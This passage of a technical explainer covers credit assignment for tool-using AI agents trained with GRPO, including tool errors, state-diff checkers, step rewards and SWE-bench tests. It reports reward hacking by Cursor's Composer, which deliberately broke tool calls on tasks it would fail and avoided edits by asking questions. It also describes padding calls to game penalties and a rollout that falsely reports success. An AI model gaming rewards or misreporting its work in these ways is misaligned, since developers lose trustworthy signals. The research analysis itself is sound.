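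| Valid call that raises an error | The agent asks the product tool for an item number that doesn't exist | "Item not found" | The tool can't do what the call asks, perhaps because of an earlier mistake |
| Fault of the environment | The agent makes the right call while the shop's server is overloaded | "Timed out" | Almost nothing about the call, which might work a minute later |
| Successful call that was the wrong one | The agent writes the smaller red kettle to the order | A confirmation | The write went through |

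A program can detect a malformed call or a call to a missing tool by checking the call against the list of tools, without running anything. A valid call that raises an error needs more interpretation. If the agent searches for a customer by email address, gets "not found" and then tries the phone number, the first search was a sensible way to find out whether the email address would work.

Timeouts can be ambiguous too. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. When code times out, the agent has often written an endless loop or too heavy a computation, but an overloaded server would produce the same message. One training step can generate 45,000 calls, so they built a separate service to run the code, which returns results in 0.3 seconds on average. With a slower service, more of the errors would have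 come from the server instead of the agent's code.

Calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing matter more as agents improve. *SENTINEL* uses a language model to sort its retail agent's failures into types. The agent picks the wrong variant of a product, acts on the wrong order or leaves out a required action more often than it simply chooses the wrong tool. The shop's tools return no error for most of these mistakes, so training on error messages can't correct them.

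### Errors in rewarded rollouts

Terminal reward may not reflect a failed tool call, even when the error message is clear. Shang and colleagues measured the share of tool calls that failed in rollouts with a correct final answer. Under plain GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this share fell at first and then settled at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the theory of Pernot and Retault, because an error that the agent has learned to repair reliably no longer affects the reward.

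Shang and colleagues left the reward as it was and changed which rollouts the update uses. Their method, resampling on correct, works like this:

1. The model attempts each problem 32 times, twice as often as the update needs.
2. The program keeps half of the failed rollouts, chosen at random.
3. It also keeps half of the successful rollouts, but prefers those with a low penalty score. The score is the share of tool calls that failed, plus a penalty for a missing or repeated final answer.
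4. GRPO computes advantages from the 16 remaining rollouts.

In the kettle group, rollout A made five calls, including one to the missing tool, so its penalty score is 0.2. Rollout B made four calls without an error and scores 0. The program would probably keep B and drop A, along with one of the two failures. The two remaining rollouts again have advantages of +1 and −1, but the call to the missing tool no longer receives any credit. In other groups, failed rollouts that contain the same mistake still lower its probability, because the program doesn't filter failures by quality. Over many groups, filtering therefore removes most of the mistake's undeserved credit without reducing its blame.

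With this method, the share of failed calls in rewarded rollouts kept falling for both models, accuracy improved, and answers became shorter. The final 14-billion-parameter model solved 80.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but this result reflects the whole training recipe, not this method alone.

The penalty score has three weaknesses. An agent can lower its share of failed calls by adding easy calls that always work. With five pointless lookups added, rollout A would have one error in ten calls, and its score would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. A rollout without any calls scores 0.5, as if half its calls had failed, which favours tool use even where the agent doesn't need a tool. And if every successful rollout contains an error, the program has no error-free one to prefer.

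### Why good calls can lose credit

GRPO also penalizes good tool calls in rollouts that fail for other reasons. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* works out when the penalties outweigh the credit. It adds up the advantages of all the *tool tokens*, the tokens the model writes to make its calls, in a group of rollouts.

Suppose that the group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, with rewards of 1 and 0. The correct rollouts have M_c steps in total and t_c tool tokens per step, and the incorrect ones have M_w steps and t_w tool tokens per step. The paper's version of GRPO counts each rollout's reward once per step, so the mean reward is p = M_c / (M_c + M_w) and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are then

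A_c = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(M_w / M_c) for correct rollouts, and

A_w = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(M_c / M_w) for incorrect ones.

Multiplying each advantage by the number of tool tokens that receive it gives the total credit:

M_c × t_c × A_c + M_w × t_w × A_w = √(M_c × M_w) × (t_c − t_w).

The square root is always positive, so this total is negative exactly when incorrect rollouts contain more tool tokens per step than correct ones. The proportion of correct rollouts affects only the size of the total. The update also divides the total by the number of all tokens the model wrote, which doesn't change its sign.

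In an example with four two-step rollouts, the three correct ones use 20 tool tokens per step and the incorrect one uses 30.

| | Three correct rollouts | One incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 2 |
| Tool tokens | 120 | 60 |
| Advantage | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| Credit on tool tokens | +69.3 | −103.9 |

The total is −34.6, although three quarters of the rollouts succeeded and the successful ones contain two thirds of the tool tokens. If the incorrect rollout had also used 20 tool tokens per step, the total would have been zero.

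The condition depends on how the program computes the update. If it counts each reward once per rollout and averages over all tokens, the sign depends on the number of tool tokens per rollout. If it also gives every rollout equal weight, the sign depends on the share of each rollout's tokens that belong to calls. The total is only a rough guide to what the agent learns, because an update barely changes the probability of a token that the model was almost certain to write.

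The paper reports the imbalance in a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a Python tool. Total credit on tool tokens was negative in 80.8% of 500 training batches. Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 39.0% after 200 updates and fell to 26.6% after 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% in the first 200 updates to 48% in the remaining 300. Over the same periods, the share of rollouts with at least one call rose from 68% to 72%, so the agent kept using the tool despite the negative credit, but it made more calls in rollouts that failed. This is a single training run, and the failing calls could also have caused the negative credit, because an agent whose calls fail more often writes more tool tokens in failed rollouts.

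### Long rollouts and retries

Part of the negative credit on tool-call tokens comes from averaging the update over all tokens, which gives long rollouts more weight than short ones. Suppose a correct rollout has 100 tokens, 20 of them in tool calls, and an incorrect one with the same number of steps has 300 tokens, 45 in tool calls. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The average credit on tool-call tokens is (20/100 − 45/300) / 2 = +0.025 when each rollout has equal weight, but (20 − 45) / 400 = −0.0625 when averaged over all 400 tokens.

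In the training run, averaging over tokens instead of weighting each rollout equally reversed the sign of the credit on tool tokens in most batches. It turned the credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches and from negative to positive in only 1%. With equal weighting, the credit would have been negative in only 8.2% of batches.

Failed calls make rollouts longer because agents usually try again. The trained agent made another call in the next step 89.4% of the time when its first call failed, compared with 11.9% when its first call succeeded. The median length of the text after the first call was 2,048 tokens if the call failed and 107 if it succeeded. For all four models tested on mathematics, retries were more common in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer.

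Training penalizes a retry in a failed rollout even if the retry itself works. Suppose the shop's product tool times out, and the kettle agent calls it again and gets the right record, but then wrongly writes the smaller kettle to the order. The second call was the correct response to the timeout, but it receives the same negative advantage as the wrong write. The retry also makes the rollout longer, which increases the weight of every penalty in it.

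### Three remedies for lost credit

The paper's training method, TACA, makes three changes:

- *Advantage Projection* adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool token in a group whenever the average for these tokens is negative, and so raises the average to zero. In the example with four rollouts, the average is −34.6 / 180, or −0.19. After the correction, tool tokens have an advantage of +0.77 in correct rollouts and −1.54 in the incorrect one. Reasoning tokens keep their old values.
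- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered the same problem directly. If tool use did better, the tokens that open a tool call gain credit, and those that open a direct answer lose it. If direct answers did better, the correction is reversed. It is smaller when either group contains few rollouts.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

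The table compares the paper's version of GRPO with and without these changes. The first four rows give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per question.

| Model and test | GRPO (%) | With the three remedies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.6 | 15.2 |
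| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming (unit-test score) | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop (success rate) | 56.8 | 67.2 |

Removing any one remedy lowered the first result by 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points. The drop without Advantage Projection is the best evidence that negative credit does harm, because that remedy changes only the negative credit. Supervised Replay could help even if the explanation were wrong, since practising calls that led to correct answers is useful. The paper does not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

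TACA doesn't distinguish good calls from bad ones within a rollout. Advantage Projection raises the credit of malformed calls along with the rest, and Supervised Replay stores every call from a correct rollout, including the call to the missing tool in rollout A. Shang and colleagues' resampling method removes some of these bad examples but doesn't help with good calls in failed rollouts, and an agent can have both problems at once.

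### When training ignores broken calls

A simpler way to handle invalid calls is to exclude rollouts containing them from training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe what happened when Cursor did this with Composer, its coding model. Cursor trains Composer partly on its interactions with users. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests for regressions. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours.

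Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke its calls deliberately, but a model could learn to do this without planning to. Suppose that on a hard type of task, the model makes a valid attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. The valid attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely. The broken calls are left out of the updates, so they are never penalized, and they gain part of the probability that the valid attempts lose. On easy tasks, valid attempts earn positive rewards, so they become more likely and broken calls become less likely. The model ends up breaking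 calls mainly on tasks where it would otherwise fail.

By the same arithmetic, a fix works only if a broken call scores no better than a valid attempt that fails. Otherwise, the agent can still score better by breaking the call. The penalty for badly formed calls in *Agent World Model* meets this condition. Filters that remove rollouts with broken calls exempt those calls from any penalty, even if developers add them for other reasons. For example, SimpleTIR, one of the methods that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses for comparison, removes rollouts with a step that contains neither complete code nor a final answer, because such steps can destabilise training.

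Composer also learned to avoid edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits to users' code, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however often it asked. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor spotted the trend in monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though the post doesn't explain how.

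No tool call failed in this second case, so handling errors better would not have prevented it. In both cases the model found an action that the reward didn't cover. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when training with real users than on a simulated benchmark, and that each attempt serves as a "bug report". The clarifying questions support this only in part. Cursor noticed them because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. The reward also came from real users, but it had encouraged the questions.

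### The cost of punishing errors

Some developers go further than counting broken calls as failures and deduct points for every failed call, even in successful rollouts. Shang and colleagues decided against this because these penalties need careful tuning, encourage reward hacking and can hinder exploration early in training.

A short calculation shows how a penalty can hinder exploration. Suppose that a call works with probability w, that a working call raises the chance of a correct answer by g, and that each failed call costs c. Calling the tool then pays only if

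w × g > (1 − w) × c, which means w > c / (g + c).

With g = 0.3 and c = 0.1, calling the tool raises the agent's average reward only if more than 25% of its calls work. An agent that starts at 20% gets more reward by avoiding the tool, so training teaches it to stop calling. It then gets no practice and never reaches 25%.

A model can learn to avoid a tool even without a penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 21.0% on the six mathematics benchmarks when it answered directly, but only 5.5% when it was instructed to use Python. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* also trained this model with ReTool, an earlier method that rewards correct final answers. Over the first 100 updates, only 1.5% of the rollouts used the tool, compared with 75.8% under TACA. Accuracy on the training problems was about the same, at 49% and 48%, but on the test benchmarks the ReTool model averaged 28.6% and the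 TACA model 33.2%.

Penalties for repetition can also punish an agent for acting correctly. In *SENTINEL*, training an already capable retail agent on general tasks lowered its success rate from 74.3% to 68.1%, and the paper suggests loops of repeated tool calls as one possible reason. *SENTINEL* discourages such loops with a deduction for consecutive identical calls. But repeating a call is often the right response to a server timeout, and the deduction applies there too. When the tool's error code identifies a temporary fault, a training program could exempt the next call from the penalty.

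### Recovery from temporary faults

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to faults they did not cause. The benchmark starts from 199 tasks that require the right tool call. In one part, the test program intercepts the agent's first call and returns an error instead of the result. The error has six versions: a timeout, a rate limit, a rejected login, a server failure, an unreadable reply and a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The program then scores the agent's next message, giving full credit for a correct call and none for giving up or making a wrong call.

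On average, these faults lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points across 21 models. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, while the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. The next table compares four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The last column is the accuracy without faults minus the average loss that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Without a fault (%) | After a fault (%) |
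|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of correct calls | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Imitation left the model almost unable to continue after an error. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did much less damage, but it also made the model slightly worse at handling faults. The two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B show the same pattern. The likely reason is that the training tasks required correct calls but never included an error reply, so nothing rewarded a second attempt.

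For the last row, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading tool descriptions. These tasks didn't contain faults during a call either, but after training, the model failed 702 of 1,194 tests with such faults, down from 808. In about 240 of those failures it gave up without a second call, down from 380, and in about 462 it made a wrong second call, up from 428. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent.

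An agent earns full credit for repeating a correct call after any of the six errors. In a real system, it would have to wait after a rate limit, renew a rejected login and change the call if a parameter were no longer valid. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent tries again, but not whether it has understood the error.

### Fewer errors or better recovery?

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made agents better at recovering from errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, reach a less favourable conclusion for a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained two models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with GRPO and a reward for the final answer. During training, they tested each model repeatedly on six benchmarks, both with and without the tool. The effect of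 the tool is

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it = gain − harm,

where the gain is the share of questions that the model answers correctly only with the tool, and the harm is the share that it answers correctly only without it.

The harm fell steadily in both models. The gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained with this tool before, but shrank in Qwen3-VL, which had. By the paper's measure, most of the improvement came from changes in accuracy without the tool, which made up 70% of the total change in one model and 78% in the other. A control experiment supports this. Models trained without access to the tool ended with nearly the same tool-free accuracy as models trained with it (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

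The gain from the tool shrinks partly because, as a model learns to answer more questions without it, fewer questions remain where the tool could help, and those are harder. To account for this, Ma and colleagues tracked the questions that each model had failed without the tool before training. The success rate of tool calls on this fixed set rose substantially, but it hardly improved on the questions that the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

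Zhu and colleagues measured how well agents recovered from an error, while Ma and colleagues counted how often a tool let the model answer a question it couldn't answer alone. An agent can get better at repairing faulty calls without getting better at using the results of successful ones.

Part of the difference may also be that some errors are easier to see. An agent that revises a program can read which tests failed, but an agent that crops the wrong part of an image gets no error message. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, even with the tool available. In 99 of these cases, the trained model had used the tool. It cropped the wrong region in 52 and misread a suitable crop in 37, and in the other 10 the right region was still too hard to read. In a sample of 100 cases where the model had not used the tool, it should have done so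 in 82. None of these mistakes produced a failed call that the model could have learned from.

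## What can a record of changes to the environment show about each step?

In rollout C, the agent wrote a smaller red kettle to the order, and the shop's tool returned a confirmation, not an error. Comparing the order before and after the call would expose the mistake. A *state diff* is the list of changes in the environment between two moments. If field k has the value s(k) before an action or a rollout and s′(k) afterwards, the diff is

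D = { (k, s(k), s′(k)) : s(k) ≠ s′(k) }.

A new row counts as a change from "empty", and a deleted row as a change to "empty".

### Required, permitted and forbidden changes

A diff lists what changed, and the checker still has to know what should have changed. For the kettle exchange, the shop's developers could sort the possible changes like this:

| Kind of change | Field | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
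| Required | Item on the order | Blue kettle → red kettle of the same size |
| Permitted | Stock of red kettles | 12 → 11, updated by the shop's own software |
| Permitted | Time of the last edit | Any new value |
| Forbidden | Everything else, such as the delivery address or another order | Any change |

A rollout passes if its diff contains every required change and no other changes except permitted ones. Rollouts A and B pass. Rollout C fails because the new value of the item field is wrong. Rollout D fails because its diff is empty, although the agent reported that the exchange was done.

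The permitted changes can be hard to specify. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, train a tutoring agent that manages a student's files, learner profile, event log and reminders. When the agent logs a learning event, the software automatically updates parts of the profile. The checker replays these updates to separate them from the agent's own edits. The log entry itself is allowed after the student hands in new work, unless the log already contains that work. It is not allowed after only an explanation, because it would change the student's record of mastery although the student has done nothing.

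### Comparing final states and comparing changes

τ²-bench's comparison of the final database with a reference catches every side effect, since any extra change makes the two differ. But it also fails an agent over a harmless difference, such as a timestamp, unless the developers exclude that field.

A checker can instead compare the agent's changes with a reference set of changes. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for tool-using agents partly on how the cumulative change in the environment compares with what the user wants, and partly on how well the agent communicates. Its system automatically generates databases, tools and tasks, then runs a solution to each task in a sandbox and discards those that fail. Running such a solution on a fresh copy of the database and recording what changed also produces a reference set.

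If both runs start from the same database and the checker allows no exceptions, the two comparisons give the same yes-or-no answer. A list of changes has the advantage that the checker can allow particular extras and give credit for partly finished work. But partial credit can hide side effects. One such score is the share of required changes that the agent got right,

S = (number of required fields with the correct final value) / (number of required fields).

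An agent that exchanges the kettle and also cancels the customer's other order scores 1, because the cancelled order isn't among the required fields.

AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, guards against this. It runs unit tests on the final state, and Wang and colleagues note that it also checks for unintended side effects. In the shop, one test would check that the order contains the red kettle, and another would fail if any other order had changed.

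Even a complete comparison of the starting and final states misses temporary changes. If the agent overwrites the delivery address and later restores it, the final diff doesn't include the address, although the warehouse may already have printed a label with the temporary one. The tutoring system therefore saves a snapshot of the whole workspace after every tool call.

### Training with side-effect checks

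In the tutoring experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters attempted 60 tasks three times each before training. Its teaching content passed in 169 of the 180 attempts, but 77 of those 169 failed the checks on the workspace or the order of work. A reward for content alone would have counted those 77 as successes.

Wang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and the reward

R = (1 − C) × (0.35 T + 0.35 P + 0.30 J).

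T is the share of required effects that the agent achieved, P is the share of ordering rules that it followed, and J is a language model's score for the saved teaching material. C is 1 if any snapshot contains a serious violation, such as an unsupported change to the student's mastery record, and 0 otherwise. When C is 1, the attempt gets no credit.

After 250 updates, attempts with side-effect violations fell from 84 to 18 out of 180, and failures of required state checks fell from 63 to 1. The content pass rate hardly changed. The rate of passing all checks, weighted by task category, rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues wrote the test tasks separately from the training tasks, but both sets used the same tools and categories. They didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so the diff checks may not account for all of the improvement.

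An agent can also avoid the zero reward for forbidden changes by changing nothing. Performance improved most clearly on tasks that called for restraint, with successes on explanation tasks rising from 13 to 30 out of 30. On diagnostic feedback, where the agent must read the student's history and then make selective edits, successes stayed at 12 out of 30. Wang and colleagues attribute this to giving every step of a rollout the same advantage. The update used only one number per rollout, although the snapshots recorded what each call changed.

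### States read from a database and states inferred by a model

A diff's quality depends on how well the environment's state is recorded. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Agent World Model, a system that generates 1,000 artificial apps, each with its own database to record the state, and code that compares the database before and after every attempt. A language model then reads the results of this comparison together with the agent's transcript and gives one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

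The final verdict comes from a model because the generated apps can be faulty. To save money, the developers accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage of generating them. A tool may update only half of the relevant records, or time out. The database would then correctly show that the order had not changed, but the fault could lie with the shop's software rather than the agent. The developers found code combined with a model judge more robust than code alone, though the judge brings back some of the uncertainty that the database was meant to remove.

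When an environment has no database to read, a language model can infer a *proxy state* from the transcript, such as "order: one red kettle, exchanged", and a checker can compare it with the expected result. This is more flexible, but small errors add up. If the model infers each field correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of ten fields right only 82% of the time. The inference also depends on the evidence in the transcript. In rollout D, a model that relied on the agent's closing message would record an exchange that never happened, while the shop's database would still list the blue kettle.

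### From diffs to step rewards

With a snapshot after every call, a program can turn the diffs into step scores. Let S_t be the share of required changes present after step t. The step's score is the progress it made:

ΔS_t = S_t − S_{t−1}.

The scores of a rollout add up to S_T − S_0, so undoing and repeating the exchange earns nothing extra, as with potential-based shaping.

In rollout A the steps score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, because only the last one changed the order. Finding the account, reading the order and looking up the red kettle leave no diff, so they score the same as the call to the missing tool. Logging every read in the database wouldn't help much, because the log would show that the agent had opened a product record but not whether it needed that record.

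A program that credits reads needs evidence beyond the record of changes. *TRACE* uses the known answer, while *TRCA* (August 2026) uses fixed rules that also cover what a tool's reply reveals.

### How TRCA scores a step

Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark, five in each of three categories. *Evidence* rules detect newly revealed information that the task needs. *Execution* rules detect an accepted action that completes part of the task, and *Invalidity* rules detect malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated actions. A program fills in the details of each task, such as the requested colour, and applies the rules to every step, so training needs no judge model.

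The rules produce two scores. The foundational score, F, adds up all the rules that a step triggers, with a minus sign for Invalidity. The breakthrough score, B, counts only Evidence and Execution rules that no earlier step in the rollout has triggered. The step reward is

r = 0.2 F + 0.8 B.

Suppose each rule is worth 0.1. The kettle agent gets 0.1 when it first finds the red kettle, and 0.02 if a later call triggers the same rule again. It loses only 0.02 for calling the missing tool, because B doesn't include Invalidity rules.

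The program then adds up the rewards from each step onwards, including the terminal reward, and discounts later ones by 5% per step. It compares the total with those of other actions taken in a similar situation, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. In the kettle group, all four rollouts reach a point where the agent has just read the order. If the terminal reward arrives with the write and no rule rewards the wrong size, the next actions receive:

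| Next action | Total from here on | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: calls the missing tool, later succeeds | 1.07 | +1.92 |
| B: looks up the product, later succeeds | 1.145 | +2.07 |
| C: looks up the product, later picks the wrong size | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| D: falsely reports success | 0 | −2.09 |

The terminal reward still has the most influence. The bad call in A gets almost as much credit as the good lookup in B, and the good lookup in C gets heavy blame. The rules have more influence when all attempts fail. Suppose that after reading the order, one agent calls the missing tool and stops, two look up the right product but do nothing useful afterwards, and one gives up immediately. Their advantages are −1.17, +0.99, +0.99 and −0.81. Plain GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero.

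Groups of attempts with no success are common early in training. When *TRCA* sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 85.6% of the groups had none. Raters found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, but they counted any action that the environment accepted, so even a pointless lookup could qualify.

The next table shows success rates for the same model on household tasks and online shopping, averaged over three training runs. GraphGPO credits each step based on how the states it visits connect to successful endings.

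| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 75.5 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 78.4 |

GiGPO is the closest baseline to TRCA, because it also compares actions from matching situations but has no rules for scoring them. TRCA clearly outperforms GiGPO on both benchmarks. Its lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is negligible, since TRCA's own results there had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. TRCA's gains could come from crediting the right steps or from having more reward to learn from.

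### An experiment with one batch of rollouts

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, separate the two explanations. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, attempt eight retail tasks from τ²-bench six times each. They then trained several copies of the model on these same 48 rollouts, with a single policy update, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The four main versions assigned credit as follows:

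- *Binary:* the reward is 1 for a fully correct result and 0 otherwise.
- *Graded, spread evenly:* the reward is the share of database changes that are right, and every step gets the rollout's advantage, A_i, as in ordinary GRPO.
- *Graded, on progress steps:* the reward is the same, but the program divides A_i among the steps in proportion to their positive ΔS_t.
- *Graded, on random steps:* the program moves the weights from the progress steps to randomly chosen steps.

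They tested each copy on 19 other tasks, four times each, and measured the share of required changes that it got right.

| Training | Score | Difference from even spreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Binary | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded, spread evenly | 0.563 | – |
| Graded, on progress steps | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded, on random steps (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.052 |

The graded reward helped because it distinguished between more attempts. On average, attempts in the same group received different scores in 65% of groups with the binary reward, compared with 90% with the graded rewards. Fine gradations weren't necessary, since training with a three-level reward gave a score of 0.560.

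More surprisingly, assigning the credit to the steps that made progress worked no better than assigning it to random steps. Zhou and colleagues conclude that concentrating the credit does harm, whichever steps receive it.

The main comparison is too small to settle this. On all five seeds, putting credit on progress steps scored lower than spreading it evenly, but the average gap is only about 2.2 times its standard error. The comparison between progress steps and random steps is even less precise. On the four seeds they share, random steps scored 0.014 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.10. Choosing the right steps could therefore have a benefit as large as the whole gap between progress steps and even spreading without being detected.

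The harm from the binary reward may also be limited to a single update. Over a full training run on ALFWorld, GRPO with a success-or-failure reward raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the TRCA experiments from 4.1% to 77.9%.

### Verifier information density

In 98% of the retail rollouts, all the measured progress fell on the final write, although success required a chain of five to eight tool calls. Zhou and colleagues start their explanation with the reads in this chain. The reads were necessary because, in every successful rollout, they supplied the order, item and product numbers for the write. In a sample of 16 successful rollouts, 72 of the 76 identifiers in the final writes did not appear in the user's instructions.

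They define the *verifier information density* as

V_d = k / C,

where C is the number of steps in the necessary chain and k is the number whose correctness the verifier exposes. They measure k as an effective number of steps, which for step weights w_t is (Σ w_t)² / Σ w_t². Two equal weights give k = 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. With k = 1 and a chain of five to eight calls, V_d is between 0.12 and 0.20. Rollout B, with three reads and one write, has a density of 0.25.

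A checker that records only changes of state can't raise V_d above the share of steps in the chain that are writes, unless it has extra labels or uses a learned judge. Other benchmarks have the same limitation. SWE-bench (code repair), WebArena (web tasks) and OSWorld (desktop software) run their scoring programs once, on the final state. BFCL checks the state throughout a task, but on average this exposes only about two of the five or six steps in the chain, a density of about 0.4.

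To find out when concentrating credit on exposed steps works better than spreading it evenly, Zhou and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could set the density V_d directly. Each attempt has 12 steps, but only a hidden subset matters, and a correct step counts only if all the important steps before it were correct. Both methods assign the same total credit. When the verifier exposed only the final total, concentrating credit scored 0.43 lower than spreading it evenly. When the verifier exposed every important step, concentrating credit scored 0.36 higher. The two methods scored equally at a density of about 0.81, and this crossover point ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for chains of four to ten steps.

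This crossover has appeared only in the artificial task. Zhou and colleagues tried to raise the density for a real 8-billion-parameter model by labelling which reads were correct, but concentrated credit still did no better than even spreading. They take this as further support for even spreading, but the experiment also didn't confirm the prediction that concentrated credit does better at high density. Developers therefore can't apply 0.8 as a threshold to their own agents.

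### Larger tests of concentrated credit

Further tests on BFCL used more seeds. With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, putting credit on the steps visible to the checker lowered success by 3.6 percentage points compared with spreading credit evenly, and putting it on random steps lowered success by 3.4. The 0.2-point difference between the two had a 95% interval of about three points either way. With ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama model specialised in tool calls, concentrated credit did 4.8 points worse over 32 seeds.

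These comparisons mix two effects. Even spreading gives the full advantage to each of a rollout's n steps, so it hands out n × A_i in total, while the concentrated versions hand out only A_i. In the τ²-bench experiment, a cap on the size of each update reduced the importance of this difference. For ToolACE, Zhou and colleagues removed it by giving each step A_i / n, and then varied how many steps shared the credit:

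| Steps that share the total credit A_i | Success compared with all steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One, with the most visible progress | −4.8 |
| About three, visible to the checker | −1.7 |
| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 |

Success was 3.3 points higher with ordinary GRPO, which gives A_i to every step, than with A_i / n. Crediting only the visible steps therefore did 5.0 points worse than ordinary GRPO, and about two thirds of that gap came from the smaller total credit. With equal totals, crediting the single step was the only option that did clearly worse than crediting all steps, and sharing the credit among three random steps barely lowered success. This is good evidence against putting all credit on the final write, but much weaker evidence against crediting a few well-chosen steps.

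Another test gave earlier steps credit for later progress by weighting each step in proportion to the progress made from that step onwards. In the kettle rollout, all the progress comes with the final write, so the reads get the same weight as the write. With five seeds on BFCL, this version beat crediting only the visible steps by 4.5 points and was statistically indistinguishable from spreading the same total over all steps.

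Even spreading still has the cost that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes, since good calls in failed rollouts share the blame.

### Reconciling the results with gains from step credit

These results don't contradict the gains reported for step-credit methods, because most of them don't concentrate a fixed amount of credit on the writes. *TRCA* credits reads, passes later rewards back to earlier steps and keeps the GRPO advantage on every action. *TRACE* also credits reads and keeps the outcome reward. The search agent that Zeng and colleagues trained had only two steps, and a rule scored both, so its density was at its maximum.

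These gains don't prove that locating the right steps helps, either. A step-credit method could also raise success by adding reward where all attempts fail, by covering more of the chain or by increasing the total credit. Zhou and colleagues propose a *shuffled-credit control* to isolate the effect of location. The training program computes the method's step credits as usual, then moves them to random steps of the same rollout. This removes the information about which step earned which credit, while keeping the total credit and the number of credited steps the same.

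For TRCA, the shuffle should come after the program has computed the final advantages. If the program shuffled the rule scores before that, the sums over later steps would smooth out much of the difference between the shuffled and original versions. A third version would spread each rollout's total credit evenly across its steps. If TRCA beat the shuffled version, it would matter which steps receive the credit. If the two performed equally well and both beat plain GRPO, the gain would come from the additional reward or its larger total. If even spreading beat both, concentrating credit on particular steps would be harmful.

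All versions should start from the same rollouts and be tested on the same batch. When Zhou and colleagues retested four trained models under identical settings, scores shifted by −0.042 to +0.159, and most of these shifts were larger than the effect they were measuring. The control also has to last a whole training run, because a habit such as calling the missing tool may take many updates to grow or fade. After the first update, each version collects its own rollouts, so the comparison becomes noisier and needs more seeds than a comparison of single updates.

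## Do regression tests teach an agent to fix the code or to pass the tests?

An order record shows directly whether the customer is getting a red kettle. When the task is to repair the shop's software, the state diff is a *patch*, a list of changed lines of code. Many different patches can be correct, so developers usually judge a patch by running tests on the changed program.

### The two sets of tests

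SWE-bench, the code-repair benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a written report of a fault or missing feature that a developer has since resolved. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, every task comes with two sets of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix.
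- *Pass-to-pass tests*, or regression tests, pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch hasn't damaged anything else.

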